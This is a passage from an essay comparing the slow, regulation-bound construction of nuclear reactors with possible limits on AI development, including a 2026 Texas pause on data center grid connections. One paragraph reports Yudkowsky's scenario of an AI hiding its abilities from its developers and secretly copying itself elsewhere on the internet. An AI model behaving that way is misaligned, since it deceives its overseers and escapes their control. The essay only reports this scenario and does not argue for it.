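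England's failed bans on exporting spinning machines are good evidence that one country cannot keep a valuable technology from its rivals. They provide little evidence about whether a country can slow large projects on its own soil, because a spinning machine could be smuggled out in a crate and a power plant cannot. Nuclear power fits this distinction, since reactor construction slowed in the United States while Japan and France went on building reactors derived from American designs.

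The same researchers also have a model in which bottlenecks matter less than in the formula above. Suppose AI does 90 percent of all tasks at almost no cost. Under the formula, a project made of those tasks can become at most ten times faster. In their model, the workers and machines that AI frees move to the remaining 10 percent of tasks, and people can partly replace the scarce outputs with the abundant ones. With values they consider plausible, total output rises about 100-fold. They warn that this assumes nearly unlimited output from automated tasks and that the change could still take decades.

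A growing economy can shift its resources more easily than a construction site can, because it could build something other than reactors. Crews at power plant projects were already getting in one another's way, so sending thousands more people to one reactor would not have finished it proportionally faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks institutions would tightly constrain AI-led development until an AI was capable enough to bypass them, at which point the constraint would suddenly end. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he responds to an essay by Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, which means AI would visibly transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought this required weaker AI systems to get through regulation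 and reluctance across the whole economy, and he doubted that they would. Designers could already produce a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time".

Yudkowsky therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how institutions affect ordinary AI but disagrees about what comes afterward. His vaccine example leaves out that clinical trials, though partly bureaucracy, also test whether a vaccine works, and that somebody has to build the factories. He uses nuclear examples for other purposes, such as comparing a sudden jump in AI with the first reactor, in Chicago, which was almost critical an hour before it started.

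### Ways around the institutions

Finishing the design before building is the best-supported way to save time, and it breaks no rules. St. Lucie 2 had most of its drawings from the reactor next door, and Germany's last three reactors shared one design that the authorities reviewed once. AI could help most here, by completing and checking thousands of drawings before crews arrive. At Vogtle, the design was certified but the detailed engineering was unfinished. Even with complete drawings, the project would have needed suppliers who could make the parts.

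Changing the law has usually been slow. Congress enacted the combined license 14 years after President Carter proposed his licensing bill. The executive orders of May 2025 worked faster, but the test reactors that followed were tiny. The commercial permits of 2026 were issued several months faster than those of the early 1970s, but that gain is small compared with 132 months of construction.

A supportive state can remove much of the waiting, but state support in France, South Korea and China did not prevent long delays with new designs. Support can also disappear, as it did in Japan after Fukushima. Amodei's new jurisdictions would therefore need experienced builders and governments that stayed committed throughout the project.

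A developer can choose a technology that needs fewer permits. The Energy Department's test reactors avoided NRC licensing this way, but a reactor that sells power to the public cannot. Software often needs no permit to reach users, so this route is far more open to AI than to nuclear power.

Breaking the law has worked badly for reactor builders. In South Korea, forged test results later delayed two new reactors. A large plant is easy to find and depends on suppliers, lenders and a grid operator, any of whom can stop it.

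AI systems might break rules that are easier to evade. In one scenario Yudkowsky sketches, an AI hides its abilities from its developers and secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Amodei assumes that an aligned AI, one that shares its developers' intended values, would not want to break laws or harm people. On his account, institutions would still bind an aligned AI, while a misaligned one would be dangerous for other reasons.

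### Data centers and the Texas grid

AI data centers are already facing delays. On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main grid. That day the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), paused its first joint study of large new users and stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. Abbott had called Texas the country's AI epicenter less than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

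Abbott's stated reason for the audit was the size of the queue. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) puts it at 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The grid's record peak demand, set 12 days before the order, was about 91 gigawatts. Abbott also complained that some data centers had not answered a state survey on their water and power use.

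On September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to hold back permits for data centers. The regulator resumed normal reviews eight weeks later, on November 16. But by November 28 the grid pause had lasted nearly four months, with no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports were due on December 10. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a moratorium on data centers as soon as she takes office in January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. New York began its own year-long halt in July.

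Much of the queue was never likely to be built. In September ERCOT gave 204 projects, totaling about 66 gigawatts, a conditional place in its top tier and left 373 others, totaling about 302 gigawatts, out of the study. Thomas Gleeson, chairman of the state's utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Reactor licensing had a similar problem in 1974, when the AEC accepted applications for many reactors that their owners later postponed. In both cases, reviewers had to sort serious projects from doubtful ones while everybody waited. A 2025 Texas law started to address this by making large users prove they control a site and commit money before ERCOT studies them.

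Some builders have a way around the pause. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order may not apply to sites that generate all their own power without a grid connection, or to sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. Michael Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026), published on the energy news site OilPrice, finds that the projects actually being built have their own power and a committed customer. It cites a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without the grid, but gives no dates that would show how many months this saved.

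Builders that use private gas generators still need air permits from regulators. For eight weeks the environmental regulator was under orders not to issue them for data centers. Kern cites a report by two advocacy groups that, within days of those orders, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centers. The governor's office replied that no permits had been approved.

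Data centers can also open in stages, whereas a reactor produces nothing until it is complete, and its owner pays interest in the meantime. By September 10, the cloud company Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at a large campus in Abilene, Texas, and Kern cites an Epoch AI estimate that these could draw 618 megawatts. A four-month pause would delay the last buildings of such a campus and leave the others running.

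Opposition to data centers in Texas resembles the opposition to nuclear plants. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and activists in Cameron County have protested against a SpaceX data center. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual audit answers, but only six had agreed by December 3, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman urged the others to agree and show that they were good neighbors before the legislature met. At Seabrook and Shoreham, a lack of cooperation from neighbors still caused problems for the utilities after they had finished building.

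The Texas record covers only months, and the pause might end soon or become longer under the new governor. But it already shows that a state can stop much of its AI construction within a day and that richer or better-prepared builders may avoid part of the delay.

### Why a power plant may be a poor comparison

Utilities in the 1970s had unusually weak reasons to hurry. They sold the same electricity whether it came from a reactor or a coal plant, state commissions set their prices, and a late plant could be convenient when demand grew slowly. An AI company that expects an enormous profit from being first will pay for overtime, spare parts and its own power station. Epoch AI's researchers argue that governments also have more reason to hurry, because the expected gains from AI are far larger than those from nuclear power were.

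Weapons programs differ even more, because they have one buyer, work in secret, and can get priority over everyone else when a government is at war. The builders of Hanford B needed no license and faced no intervenors. Military AI could avoid the same sources of delay, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their analysis because of its classified capabilities and special dynamics. Secrecy does not shorten experiments or production, though. Hanford's physicists discovered the xenon problem only by running the reactor.

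Copies of software take little time to make. A programmer can change a program and send the new version to every user the same day, so a late change costs much less than cutting out a pipe support. If one government forbids the software, a company can also offer it from another country. These advantages shrink when the software does something dangerous in the physical world. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can drive a car but cannot put it on the road without official approval.

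Training the most advanced AI systems is the part of the AI industry most like a power plant, because it needs large buildings, scarce equipment and a lot of electricity in one place. In 2023, Epoch AI's researchers thought governments could enforce limits on very large training runs for some time, because such runs are hard to hide. They expected enforcement to become harder as better software reduced the computing power a given system needs.
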